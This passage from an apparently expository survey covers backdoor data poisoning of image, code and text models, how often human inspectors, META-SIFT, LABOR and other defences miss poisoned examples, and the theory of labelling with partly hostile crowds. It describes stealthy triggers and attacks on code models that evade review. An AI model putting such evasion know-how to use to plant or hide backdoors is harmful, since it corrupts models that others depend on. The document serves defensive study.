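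### Training, sharper pictures and computer code

Training helps people find crude triggers. *WaNet* (2021), which introduced a backdoor attack that slightly warps the picture, reports a test on photographs of traffic signs. Forty people learned how each attack works, then judged whether each of 50 pictures was genuine or an altered copy. Half were altered, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The participants were wrong at most 7.7% of the time for earlier attacks, but 28% of the time for warping. They had to recognise the trigger itself, whereas participants in the study by Zeng and colleagues could identify a poisoned example by its wrong label.

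Higher resolution did not help people spot a newer attack. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a test in which 20 participants, who had heard what triggers typically look like, tried to find the one poisoned picture in each group of five. They saw 200 groups from each of three datasets, two of which have high-resolution pictures, and did no better than guessing, which fails 80% of the time. The researchers were testing their own attack and had an interest in showing that it is hard to see, but the participants knew that every group contained exactly one poisoned picture, which nobody inspecting real scraped data would know.

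Some backdoor attacks work without altering the picture. *The Design and Development of a Game to Study Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes an attack on crowdsourced data in which the attacker mislabels pictures that contain a chosen object. If the attacker labels every husky beside a red ball "wolf", a search for altered pixels will find nothing, but a worker who checks the labels can catch the mislabelled pictures.

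The pattern is similar for computer code. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), developers reviewed training data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned. They easily found poisoned examples whose trigger was fixed or generated from a grammar, but could not distinguish those made by a subtler method, AFRAIDOOR, from normal code. *SABER* (2024) describes an attack on models that write out their reasoning before they write code. People took 21 minutes on average to find all of its poisoned examples, compared with 13.67 and 9.67 minutes for two earlier attacks. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time could therefore check fewer examples, whatever the error rate.

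### What a missed poison costs

Zeng and colleagues also put known poisons into the trusted sets of five defences. For four, they used BadNets, an attack by Gu and colleagues that adds a fixed patch to a picture and changes its label. They tested the fifth, Meta-Weight-Net, against wrong labels, so they put mislabelled pictures into its trusted set.

| Defence | Measure | Clean trusted set | Bad examples added | Contaminated set | Guessing or no defence |
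|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisons caught | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD | Ranking score (AUC) | 99.92% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate | 18.83% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate | 12.58% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Test accuracy | 91.18% | 20 in 100 | 81.84% | 69.99% |

MNTD's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

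The frequency detector probably fails because it learns to treat the trigger on the bad picture as normal. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU fail because a poison in the trusted set pairs the real trigger with the attacker's label, so the training meant to remove the backdoor also reinforces it. According to Zeng and colleagues, I-BAU is more sensitive than Neural Cleanse because it adds a trigger to fewer trusted pictures, which leaves less to outweigh the poisons.

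The paper's abstract describes a dramatic decline in all five defences with less than 1% contamination, and Han and colleagues repeat the claim. The table supports it only for I-BAU, which was tested at 0.8%. The frequency detector and MNTD were tested at 1%, Neural Cleanse at 3% and Meta-Weight-Net at 20%. Because the table gives only one contamination level for each defence, it doesn't show where the decline begins.

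Meta-Weight-Net raised accuracy by about 12 points over training with no defence, even when 20% of the labels in both its trusted set and its training data were wrong. That trusted set was no cleaner than an unchecked random sample of the training data. A team that faces only accidental labelling errors can therefore tolerate many more mistakes in its trusted set than one that faces a backdoor.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the frequency detector's 3.11% is an extreme figure. The researchers drew the detector's 100 trusted pictures at random from data that was 5% poisoned, so the set would have contained about five poisons on average. The detector caught 45% of the BadNets poisons and between 0.2% and 53% of those from four other attacks. With a clean set, it caught at least 89% for every attack. Contamination always did serious damage, but how much did not depend only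 on the number of poisons. With a randomly drawn set, I-BAU worked no better than no defence, and attacks succeeded 93% to 99% of the time.

All the backdoor poisons in these experiments had wrong labels, which inspectors usually notice. The poisons that inspectors usually miss have correct labels and could affect a trusted set differently. For example, a correctly labelled speed-limit sign with the attacker's sticker still pairs the sticker with "speed limit", but a model can also learn the label from the sign itself, so training on it may reinforce the backdoor less. These poisons could still do just as much harm to a detector that learns what normal pictures look like.

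### How many poisons get past an inspection

Suppose the team draws 1,000 pictures at random from a scrape that is 1% poisoned, and one inspector checks each picture. On average, ten of the pictures are poisoned. The figures below are calculations from the error rates that Zeng and colleagues measured, not experimental results.

| What the attacker changed | Expected misses | Chance of no misses | Contamination of the accepted pictures |
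|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.8 | 43% | 0.09% |
| Label and input | 1.1 | 34% | 0.12% |
| Input only | 8.6 | 0.02% | 0.95% |

The expected number of misses is 1,000 × 0.01 × the miss rate. For attacks on label and input, the chance that a given picture is poisoned and the inspector misses it is 0.01 × 0.108 = 0.00108, so the chance of no misses among 1,000 pictures is (1 − 0.00108)^1,000, or 34%.

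About 900 clean pictures remain after inspection. If the attacker changed both labels and inputs, about one poisoned picture remains too, well below the eight in 1,000 that defeated I-BAU. The effect of a single poisoned picture on I-BAU is unknown. The frequency detector needs only 100 of the accepted pictures, and the chance that these include a poisoned one is about 11%. If the attacker changed only the inputs, that chance is 61%, and the share of poisoned pictures in the whole set is slightly above the level at which BadNets poisons defeated I-BAU.

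The estimates are probably optimistic. Inspectors may be less alert when one picture in 100 is poisoned than when one in ten is. The estimates also average over ten attacks, and the one the team faces may be harder to see than most.

The team can have three people inspect each picture, but the best way to combine their answers depends on the attack. The results below assume that the inspectors make mistakes independently.

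| Rule for rejecting a picture | Missed: label and input changed | Missed: input only changed | Clean pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only inspector rejects it | 10.8% | 86% | 9.1% |
| At least two of three reject it | 3.2% | 95% | 2.3% |
| At least one of three rejects it | 0.13% | 64% | 25% |

Majority voting usually improves labels, but it makes inspection worse when only the input has changed. Most inspectors miss such poisons, so the majority usually outvotes the one person who notices something. If one rejection from three inspectors is enough to discard an example, the miss rate is the single-inspector rate cubed. For attacks on both label and input, that is 0.108³ = 0.13%, which gives a 99% chance of catching all ten poisons. For input-only attacks, it is 0.86³ = 64%, so about six of the ten still get through.

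The stricter rule rejects 25% of the clean pictures (1 − 0.9087³). To get 1,000 accepted pictures, the team has to start with about 1,350 and pay for some 4,000 judgements. Blurred or unusual pictures probably attract more suspicion and are rejected more often, so the accepted set may contain too many easy ones.

The 0.13% figure also assumes that inspectors make mistakes independently. Suppose they all miss the same tenth of the poisoned examples, perhaps because these are blurred cats that could pass for the dogs on their labels, and each inspector misses 0.9% of the rest. A single inspector still misses 10.8% on average, but three together miss about 10%. The figure for three inspectors could therefore be anywhere between 0.13% and 10.8%, and the averages that Zeng and colleagues report do not narrow this range.

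### Finding two poisons for SAGE

SAGE needs two confirmed poisons before it can start. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Han and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training pictures but kept the labels correct. An inspector who catches 14% of such poisons will find one in every 714 pictures on average (1/(0.01 × 0.14)), so finding two takes about 1,430. To have a 95% chance of finding at least two, the inspector needs to check about 3,400.

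These inspections do not confirm that any picture is poisoned. By the time the inspector has rejected two poisoned pictures, they will also have rejected about 130 clean ones, and someone with forensic skills will have to examine them all to find the two. A forensic expert who made no mistakes would need to examine only about 200 pictures drawn at random. The 1,430 ordinary inspections would therefore save the expert about a third of the work, which is unlikely to justify their cost.

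Ordinary inspectors are not much better at supplying the 20 clean examples SAGE needs. If 0.95% of the pictures they accept are poisoned, a set of 20 has about a 17% chance of including at least one poisoned picture. Poisoned pictures usually come from a single class, so the one in the set would be in the class where SAGE most needs a clean example.

### Letting software choose the clean examples

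META-SIFT, the automatic method of Zeng and colleagues, looks for the split of the data on which training and testing disagree most. It trains a classifier on one part and measures its loss on the other. If the first part is clean and the second is poisoned, the loss will be high, because the poisons have labels or features that the classifier did not see in training. The ideal split solves

max over B of Σ ℓ(f_B(x), y), summed over the examples (x, y) outside B,

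where f_B is the classifier after training on B, and ℓ is its loss. B must contain the same number of examples from each class and at least as many examples as the defender believes to be clean. The second requirement is essential, because a classifier trained only on poisons would also do badly on clean data. Zeng and colleagues assume that poisons are in the minority, so the larger part is the clean one.

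For example, suppose ten pictures carry the label "speed limit", but three are stop signs with the attacker's sticker. A classifier trained without those three might give "speed limit" a probability of 5% for each of them. The loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.0 per picture, or 9.0 in total. If the split had left out three genuine speed-limit signs, the classifier might give the label a probability of 90% for each, for a total loss of 0.3, so the first split scores much higher.

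Nobody can try every split of 50,000 pictures. META-SIFT instead gives each picture a weight between 0 and 1, using a small network like the one in Meta-Weight-Net. It has no trusted set on which to adjust that network, so it uses the low-weighted pictures as the test data:

1. Train a classifier on all the data once, with equal weights.
2. Go through the data again in batches. For each batch, take a trial training step with the current weights, adjust the weighting network to raise the loss on the low-weighted pictures, and then take the real step with the new weights.
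3. Repeat both steps from different random starting points, five times for CIFAR-10.
4. Crop, rotate, flip and blur the pictures at random, calculate new weights with each of the five results, and average them.
5. Keep the pictures with the highest average weight in each class.

The random changes in step 4 matter because a clean picture should keep a high weight under most of them. In a test with BadNets poisons on CIFAR-10, META-SIFT could select at most 280 clean pictures before the first poison appeared without these changes. A good combination of them raised that limit to over 5,000. Repeating the process also helped, raising the limit from 1,550 pictures with one run to 5,170 with five.

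### How good is "100% precision"?

Zeng and colleagues selected 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 under each of 12 attacks, three times per attack, and report that every selected picture was clean, a precision of 100%. They obtained the same result on datasets of traffic signs and faces and on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. The selected sets also worked well in practice. The I-BAU defence reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to 10.65% with a selected set and 12.58% with a known-clean one.

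This is strong evidence, but "100%" overstates its certainty. When an attack has one target class, only the 100 pictures selected from that class can be poisons. Three runs give 300 such pictures, and even if none are poisoned, the true rate in that class could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a set of 1,000 would contain about one poison, fewer than it took to make I-BAU fail in the earlier test. The frequency detector is more sensitive to missed poisons, although a set of 100 pictures would contain only 0.1 poisons on average.

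Older methods for finding outliers did much worse and sometimes selected more poisons than a random draw would. One of them reconstructs a typical picture of each class from a trained model, then keeps the pictures closest to it. Against Narcissus on CIFAR-10, every picture it selected from the target class was a poison. The model had learned the trigger as a feature of that class, so the reconstruction may have contained the trigger.

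Poisons have to be a minority in every class, not only in the whole dataset. META-SIFT still found a clean set when 40% of the pictures in the affected classes were poisoned, but at 50% it failed, and between 12% and 32% of the pictures it selected from those classes were poisons, depending on the attack. Zeng and colleagues consider such heavy poisoning impractical, which is reasonable for a dataset of 400 million web pictures, but a small class is easier to overwhelm. If a scrape contains only 40 pictures of a rare breed, adding 40 poisons brings that class to 50%.

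An attacker who knows about META-SIFT could try to disguise the poisons. Zeng and colleagues added noise that made poisons look normal either to a clean classifier or to the weighting networks from an earlier run, and META-SIFT still selected none of them. This result is more convincing for BadNets, whose disguised poisons still worked about 90% of the time, than for Narcissus, because the noise cut Narcissus's success rate from 100% to less than 10%.

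Precision also falls as the selected set grows. On the traffic signs, META-SIFT could select about 4,000 clean pictures when the attacker had changed labels from one class to another, but under the Narcissus attack precision stayed high only up to about 2,000. Those 2,000 pictures are 5% of the dataset, which is more than most defences need but too few to train a good classifier without other data.

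### Selecting clean examples is easier than removing poisons

Han and colleagues tested META-SIFT as a poison filter, although it was not designed for that. They removed the 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to which it had given the lowest weights. These included only 24 to 105 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average, depending on the attack. Removing 1,000 pictures at random would have caught ten on average, so the ranking contained some information about which pictures were poisoned.

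The test doesn't contradict Zeng and colleagues, because a ranking can be poor at the bottom and still have no poisons in its top 1,000. Unusual clean pictures may get even lower weights than poisons, which would push the poisons only towards the middle. But if the 395 or more poisons that remained were spread evenly through the other 49,000 pictures, the top 1,000 would contain about eight. To rule this out, someone would have to count the poisons in the top 1,000 under the same attacks.

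*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tests META-SIFT in its intended role, but for a team that starts from a pretrained model. It compares META-SIFT with a new method, Topological Invariance Sifting, when 10% to 30% of the target class is poisoned. The new method selected very few poisoned examples under most of the attacks, which is a more cautious claim than 100% precision. This suggests that a team should not assume an automatically selected set will be perfectly clean under a new attack.

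Other software selects a few clean examples only as a first step. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a model trained on the poisoned data and checks how its predictions change when each picture is slightly disturbed. Pu and colleagues find that the predictions change less for poisoned pictures than for clean ones, so the method can use this difference to pick a few clean pictures. It then makes the model unlearn them and trains it further on the rest. The resulting model still recognises poisoned pictures but misclassifies clean ones, so its mistakes show which pictures are clean. Pu and colleagues report average attack success rates of almost zero against eight attacks.

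META-SIFT relies on nearly the opposite idea, that clean pictures are the stable ones. Both ideas can be right because the two methods disturb pictures differently. Cropping or rotating a picture can damage a trigger, whereas small adversarial changes may leave it strong enough to determine the backdoored model's answer. A defender who applied one method's rule to the other's disturbances could select poisoned pictures.

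### Asking people what a picture shows

People are much better at naming the object in a picture than at noticing tampering. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, use this ability in a method called LABOR:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data and its labels. If the data contain a backdoor, the classifier learns it.
2. Group the same data by similarity, without using the labels, into as many groups as there are classes.
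3. Have a person look at a few examples from each group and name the group after the class that most of them show.
4. Remove every example whose group has a different name from the class that the classifier predicts.

A husky with a trigger and the label "wolf" usually still resembles other huskies, so it ends up in the husky group. The classifier has learned the trigger and predicts "wolf". This mismatch between group and prediction exposes the poisoned example, even if the person doesn't see the trigger.

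Naming the groups takes little work. If 80% of a group belongs to one class, a majority among 15 randomly chosen examples will identify that class 99.6% of the time. For all ten groups of CIFAR-10, the person looks at 150 pictures and has about a 96% chance of naming every group correctly. A wrong name would cause most of a class to be removed, but the team would notice the mistake because two groups would have the same name.

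On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the pictures poisoned, LABOR lowered the attack success rate from 99.67% to 11.70%, while accuracy fell only from 93.01% to 92.70%. It also lowered the success rate from 99.16% to 10.35% on spoken words, and from 92.59% to 7.83% on film reviews with trigger words inserted.

LABOR also removes many clean examples. It removed 5,253 pictures from CIFAR-10, but at most 500 of them were poisons, so at least nine in ten removals were mistakes. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it removed 28,579 of 100,000 pictures when 10,000 were poisoned. Grouping by similarity is harder with so many classes, and every clean picture in the wrong group looks like a poison.

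When Luo and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with the warping attack, LABOR removed 5,327 pictures, only 74 more than when they poisoned 1% with a patch. The count should have risen by about 4,500 if LABOR caught most of the poisons and wrongly removed the same number of clean pictures in both tests. The reported fall in attack success suggests that it did catch most of the poisons, so either it wrongly removed far more clean pictures in one test than in the other, or one of the counts is wrong.

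Discarding thousands of clean pictures does little harm to a team that only needs a trusted set. LABOR misses a poison when the grouping places it in the attacker's target class. The groups for CIFAR-10 were 82.5% accurate, so if the errors were spread evenly over the nine other classes, about 2% of the poisons would survive. About ten of the 500 poisons would then remain among some 45,000 pictures, and a trusted set of 1,000 drawn from them would contain 0.2 poisons on average, compared with about one after a single inspector's check. However, real grouping errors favour similar classes, so an attacker who relabels trucks as cars would get more poisons through.

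LABOR can't detect poisoned examples whose labels are correct. A faintly altered speed-limit sign goes into the speed-limit group, and the classifier also predicts "speed limit", so there is no mismatch to detect. Luo and colleagues suggest combining LABOR with an automatic defence against these clean-label attacks.

People can also help inspect a finished model. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) proposes having a program change pictures until a suspect classifier gives a different answer. An analyst then picks out odd regions in the changed pictures as possible triggers. The paper argues for keeping a person in this process because an attacker could design adversarial examples that fool a fully automatic check. The patterns the analyst sees come from the model and may be far more conspicuous than the trigger hidden in the training data.

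## How much checking does a partly hostile crowd need?

An attacker who can't alter the pictures may still corrupt their labels by signing up as a worker, or by opening dozens of accounts that all give the same wrong answers. If enough workers are hostile, the team can't work out the correct labels from the crowd's answers alone and has to check some pictures itself. In theory, the number of checks need not grow with the dataset, but the most important assumption behind the proofs fails when an attacker tampers with pictures in ways that workers can't see.

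### Why voting fails

Suppose there are two possible labels, honest workers are right 80% of the time, and hostile workers are always wrong. If hostile workers make up a share h of the crowd, a randomly chosen answer is right with probability 0.8(1 − h). With no hostile workers, a majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. With 20% hostile workers, this falls to 75%. Hostile workers don't need a majority to defeat the vote, because honest mistakes add to their votes. At 37.5%, a random answer is right half the time, so the vote is no better than a coin toss, and above that share extra votes make the result worse.

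The Dawid–Skene model can work better when few workers are hostile. With two labels, a worker who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, once the model has identified them. But a large colluding group can skew the model's estimates, because it infers workers' accuracy from their agreement with each other.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, give a simple argument that no method can avoid this problem if fewer than half of the workers are reliable. Suppose six pictures have labels, and only the first three labels are right. Reliable workers approve pictures 1, 2 and 3. An equally large hostile group behaves the same way but with the pictures shuffled, so it approves 2, 4 and 6. Both groups approve half of the pictures, and their members agree with one another equally often, so the team can't tell from the answers which group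 is honest. If the team checks picture 1 and finds that its label is right, it can identify the group that approved it as the reliable one.

### Choosing from a short list

The semi-verified model in *Learning from Untrusted Data* generalises this situation. A fraction α of the untrusted points comes from the distribution of interest, and the rest may be anything. The few verified points are guaranteed to come from that distribution.

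In a closely related task, list-decodable learning, the learner has no verified points but may return several answers, as long as the list is short and at least one answer is accurate. A short list is often possible because false data that resemble the real data can shift the answer only a little, while false data that differ a lot form a separate cluster, which adds one more answer to the list.

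The learner then uses the verified points to choose an answer from the list, and about log(m) of them are enough for m candidates. Suppose each wrong candidate passes any one check half the time. With three candidates, the chance that either of the two wrong ones passes all ten of ten checks is about 0.2%. With 1,000 candidates and 20 checks, the chance that any wrong one passes them all is about 0.1%.

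Candidates that differ only slightly are harder to tell apart. If a hostile group labels 95% of the pictures truthfully, 20 random checks have a 36% chance of missing every lie, and the team needs about 90 checks to reduce that chance to 1%. The number of checks therefore depends mainly on how small an error rate the team wants to detect.

### The bounds for workers and organiser

Steinhardt and colleagues apply this idea to a crowd that rates items. There are n workers and n items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. At least αn workers are reliable, meaning their ratings match the organiser's on average and their errors are independent. The other workers may collude and may know how the reliable ones behave. The organiser wants the best βn items but can accept a set whose average quality is up to ε below the best set's. If quality is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and at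 least βn labels are correct, at most a fraction ε of the labels in an acceptable set are wrong.

With probability at least 99%, this is possible if

- each worker rates on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) randomly assigned items
- the organiser rates on the order of log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) random items.

Neither formula depends on n, so a crowd ten times as large, with ten times as many items, needs no more work from each worker or from the organiser. The theorem does not specify the constants in the formulas, so they show how the work grows but not exactly how much work is needed. The table sets the constants to 1 and β to 0.5.

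| Reliable workers (α) | Tolerance (ε) | Ratings per worker | Ratings by the organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | 19,500 | 160 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 312,500 | 780 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 156,000 | 200 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 2,500,000 | 920 |

As the share of hostile workers grows, the organiser has little extra work, but each worker must rate many more items. Halving α multiplies the ratings per worker by eight, and halving ε multiplies them by 16. In three of the four rows, each worker would have to rate more items than the 50,000 in the team's scrape. The bound is therefore informative only for much larger datasets, unless the hidden constant is very small.

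Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that the bound for workers can be improved. They suggest that the true requirement might be closer to log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²), which would reduce 312,500 ratings to about 230. The organiser's bound has less room for improvement, because they show that the organiser must make on the order of 1/(βε²) checks when α is no larger than β.

A crowd is usually smaller than the dataset. With m items and n workers, the ratings per worker grow in proportion to m/n, since somebody has to look at every item. If 500 workers rate 50,000 pictures, each worker's load is 100 times what it would be with as many workers as pictures.

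The organiser's column matters most for a trusted set. With 40% reliable workers and a tolerance of 0.1, the organiser checks about 780 pictures, and those pictures are already a trusted set. A team that needs only 500 examples would do better to check them itself than to involve a hostile crowd. The method is useful when a team wants to turn several hundred checks into a much larger dataset with few errors. It is poorly suited to very clean sets, because the organiser's formula gives about 124,000 checks for a tolerance of 0.01, which is roughly the contamination at which some backdoor defences failed.

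### How the two-stage method works

The method looks for large groups of workers who agree. Reliable workers rank the items in roughly the same way, so they form one group of at least αn people. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, so if α is 0.3, there are at most three. The organiser can then rate a few items and compare those ratings with each group's.

Finding the groups is the hard part, because each worker rates so few items. If each worker rates 100 of 50,000 pictures, two workers have 0.2 pictures in common on average, so comparing them directly is hopeless. The first stage therefore works with the whole table of ratings Ã, which has a row for each worker, a column for each item and zeros where a rating is missing. A program fills in a second table M, whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and represent each worker's likely choice of the best items. It maximises

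Σ Ã_ij M_ij, summed over all workers i and items j,

subject to two limits. The entries in each row may add up to at most βm, where m is the number of items. The table's nuclear norm, a measure that stays small when the rows follow only a few patterns, must also stay below a set bound. This second limit makes the program combine evidence from workers who seem to follow the same pattern, even if they have rated different items. The limit on rows prevents a spammer from gaining influence by giving top marks to half of the items when only a tenth deserve them.

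In the second stage, the organiser rates some random items, and the program scores each row of M by how well its choices did in those ratings. It then averages the αn rows with the highest scores, which gives every item a number between 0 and 1. The program selects items at random, with chances in proportion to these numbers. If the selected set does clearly worse on the organiser's ratings than the average did, the program draws again.

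The organiser has to rate items after the workers do, because hostile workers who knew which items the organiser had checked could answer those truthfully and lie about the rest. The organiser's own ratings may contain errors, as long as they are right on average and independent of one another.

### When almost every worker is hostile

Meister and Valiant's *A Data Prism* shows that a crowd's answers can be useful even if only one worker in 1,000 is reliable. Each worker answers yes-or-no questions about r randomly chosen items out of n. Reliable workers get each answer wrong with probability p, independently. The organiser can recover nearly all the true answers from a fixed number of checks if

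α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

If each worker rates ten items and reliable workers make no mistakes, the threshold is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. If reliable workers are wrong 10% of the time, it is 1/1.8¹⁰, or about 1/357.

The formula comes from counting patterns of answers. With r = 2, a pair of items has four patterns: yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no. Reliable workers give the correct pattern with probability (1 − p)², so at least a share α(1 − p)² of the workers who saw the pair will give it. If this share is above one quarter, the organiser can rule out every pattern with a share of one quarter or less without ruling out the correct one. This always rules out at least one pattern, because four shares can't all exceed a quarter. For r items there are 2^r patterns, and the condition α(1 − p)^r > 1/2^r is equivalent to the threshold above.

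At the threshold, hostile workers can choose their answers so that all 2^r patterns are equally common. The data then contain no information, so no method could tolerate more hostile workers.

Ruling out one pattern per pair may seem to reveal little, but a few checks make it go a long way. Suppose the organiser has ruled out "yes for x, no for y". If x is yes, then y must be yes too. Every pair gives at least one such implication from x to y, so one of the two answers for x must settle at least half of the other items. The method for r = 2 uses this as follows:

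1. For each item, find the answer that would settle at least half of the others, and guess the opposite.
2. Check a random sample of these guesses.
3. If every guess in the sample is right, accept the guesses for all the items, since most of them must be right.
4. If a guess is wrong, that item has the answer that settles at least half of the others, so fill those in.
5. Repeat with the items that remain.

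Each round settles at least half of the remaining items, so the number of rounds depends on how much error the organiser will accept, not on the number of items.

The drawback is that the crowd must be large. Every set of r items needs enough workers who have rated exactly that set, which takes on the order of n^r workers. The table gives the number of workers needed for 500 items, again ignoring constants.

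| Items per worker (r) | Reliable share needed, no errors | Reliable share needed, 10% errors | Order of workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 500 |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 250,000 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17% | 125 million |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10²⁷ |

No labelling platform could supply the crowds in the lower rows. The setting better fits market research, one of the paper's intended uses. A shop might have ratings from tens of thousands of customers, each of whom has rated two of its 100 products, and want to know what students think without knowing which customers are students. The students then correspond to the reliable workers, and the shop hires a few more students to rate a random sample of products.

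The number of checks, though constant, can also be large. The fast version of the method needs a number proportional to 2^(2r)/ε, where ε is the share of wrong answers that the organiser will accept. At r = 10, 2^(2r) is about a million. A different argument reduces the number to the order of (r log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With r = 10, an error of 10% and a 1% chance of failure, that expression is about 280, but the computation then takes at least on the order of n^r steps.

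Some errors will always remain. *A Data Prism* gives an example in which the organiser would have to check a fixed proportion of all the items to be sure of getting every answer right. This seriously limits defences such as the frequency detector, which failed with one bad example in 100.

### Later work

In these results the organiser wants correct answers for a fixed list of items. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, consider an organiser who wants a classifier that also works on new items. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that, with high probability, the classifier's error rate must be below a chosen level. Their setting allows most workers to be hostile and assumes that a reliable worker gets any given item wrong with probability at most η.

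Their method, which extends earlier work on crowds with some perfect workers, removes hostile workers as it goes. Suppose 40% of the workers are reliable and η is 2%. If all the hostile workers give the same wrong answer and 2% of the reliable ones join them, the wrong side has 60.8% of the votes. Any larger majority must therefore be right, apart from chance variation in who gets asked. To allow for this, the method accepts a vote only if at least 90.2% of the workers agree. Otherwise, the organiser labels the item and the method keeps only the workers who gave that label.

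When hostile workers lie, they split the vote and the organiser's answer exposes them, while their truthful answers do no harm. By the paper's formula, the reliable share in this example rises from 40% to at least 41.2% after the first check and at least 42.5% after the second. It passes 70% after at most 13 checks, and from then on the method accepts every majority vote.

These checks act as gold questions, which the method picks from the items the crowd disagrees on. Every new worker must also pass them, so hostile workers could get through by sharing the answers.

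The method also needs reliable workers to be very accurate, because each check removes some reliable workers too. Zeng and Shen require their error rate, η, to be below α/16, which is 2.5% when 40% of the workers are reliable. In CIFAR-10N, where nobody was trying to cheat, 17.7% of the individual labels were wrong. The limit applies to every item separately, so a few pictures that confuse most people are enough to break it.

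Other work returns to the general model and asks how accurate the best answer on the list can be. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, study the task of finding the average of points with d coordinates each, such as the features of clean pictures. The real points follow a bell curve of the same known width in every direction, and make up a fraction α of the data. Earlier methods kept the list short, but the error of its best answer was at least on the order of √log(1/α), however much data they had. The new result reduces the error to any chosen ε by allowing a longer list, with up to

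L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²))

answers. The paper also proves that no method can do much better.

About log(L)/ε² trusted points are then enough to choose a good answer, whatever d is. If a quarter of the data is real, ε is 0.5 and the hidden constants are 1, the formula gives about 31 trusted points. Without the untrusted data, the team would need about d/ε² trusted points, or 4,000 for 1,000 features.

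The efficient version of the method needs at least exp(L) untrusted points. L is about 2,200 in this example, so the number of points needed has over 900 digits. The result shows that a few trusted points can in principle replace thousands, but nobody could use the method at this scale.

### What attacks do to real aggregation rules

Experiments show better what happens with crowds of ordinary size. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) added simulated hostile workers to two sets of real answers. In one, workers judged whether two product listings described the same item, with three answers per question. In the other, they judged whether tweets about companies were positive, with 20 answers per tweet. The real workers were correct about 80% of the time. The study raised the hostile share from zero to 60% and compared eight aggregation rules,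 none of which used gold answers.

When hostile workers always answered wrongly, the accuracy of majority voting fell almost linearly as their share grew. Dawid–Skene and three other rules that estimate workers' reliability were more accurate at first, but their accuracy dropped to zero once the hostile share passed 40% to 50%. With two labels, zero accuracy means every label is reversed. The rules had probably converged on the solution with the two labels swapped, which a few gold answers would have ruled out.

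Hostile workers who lied about only some questions did more damage to the best rules. In one test they answered truthfully except on a targeted 20% of the product questions or 10% of the tweets. Dawid–Skene and BCC, a Bayesian relative, stayed accurate overall but lost the most accuracy on the targeted questions. Because the attackers' other answers were truthful, both rules rated them as reliable and gave their lies more weight. Overall accuracy rose as more attackers joined, so a team that looked only at that figure would have thought its labels were improving.

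According to the paper's description of its results, two methods performed best under these attacks: LAA-S, a neural network that takes all the answers to a question as input and outputs a label, and a version of majority voting that penalises unreliable workers. But the paper's summary table ranks BCC second, so only LAA-S's lead seems clear.

Attackers who knew the aggregation rule and everyone else's answers could reduce accuracy to zero with a much smaller share of the crowd, under every rule tested. Tahmasebian and colleagues consider such complete knowledge unrealistic. More answers per question weakened the attacks, but the number of questions per worker made little difference.

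In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested attackers who don't know the aggregation rule but can choose which items to label. The researchers added five hostile workers to each of four real datasets, including the two above, and let each worker label half of the items. The table shows the average share of previously correct labels that became wrong. The share of labels from hostile workers is calculated from the paper's figures.

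| Task | Honest labels per item | Hostile share of workers | Hostile share of labels | Correct labels overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about companies | 20 | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Order of events in a text | 10 | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Matching product listings | 3 | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

The 3% of workers who could overturn half of the labels supplied nearly half of all the answers. On the product listings, an honest worker labelled about 140 items and a hostile one over 4,000. If the team had limited everyone to 140 items, the five hostile accounts would have supplied under 3% of the answers. Steinhardt and colleagues' procedure for collecting ratings includes such a limit. It also assigns items at random, so attackers can't concentrate on the items where honest workers disagree. An attacker can get round the limit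 by opening more accounts, so the platform's identity checks are important.

A short test with gold questions would not have excluded these attackers. In a separate experiment with ten gold questions, hostile workers averaged 87% on the tweets and 91% on the product listings, compared with about 79% for honest workers. They scored eight to ten points below honest workers on the other two tasks, but chance alone shifts a score on ten questions by more than that.

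Both studies used simulated attackers, so the results don't show how often real workers try to sabotage labels. The main tests in the 2023 study also let attackers see other workers' answers, which a team can usually hide.

### What the theory leaves out

Steinhardt and colleagues' method and Zeng and Shen's method both take the reliable share α as an input, but a team seldom knows it. If the team sets α too high, the second stage of the ratings method will include some hostile rows in its average. Setting α too low is safer but requires many more answers.

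The proofs also assume that reliable workers make independent mistakes. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which over 60% of respondents wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. These respondents were not hostile, but their shared mistake had the same effect as a colluding majority. Workers who copy answers from the same language model can also form such a group. The organiser's checks can expose such a group only if another large group of workers knows the right answers.

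Tampering that honest workers can't see is a more basic problem. Steinhardt and colleagues allow reliable workers to be harsher or more lenient than the organiser, but they must rank items in roughly the same order. If r_j is the organiser's rating of item j and A_j is a reliable worker's average rating, then for any two items with r_j ≥ r_k,

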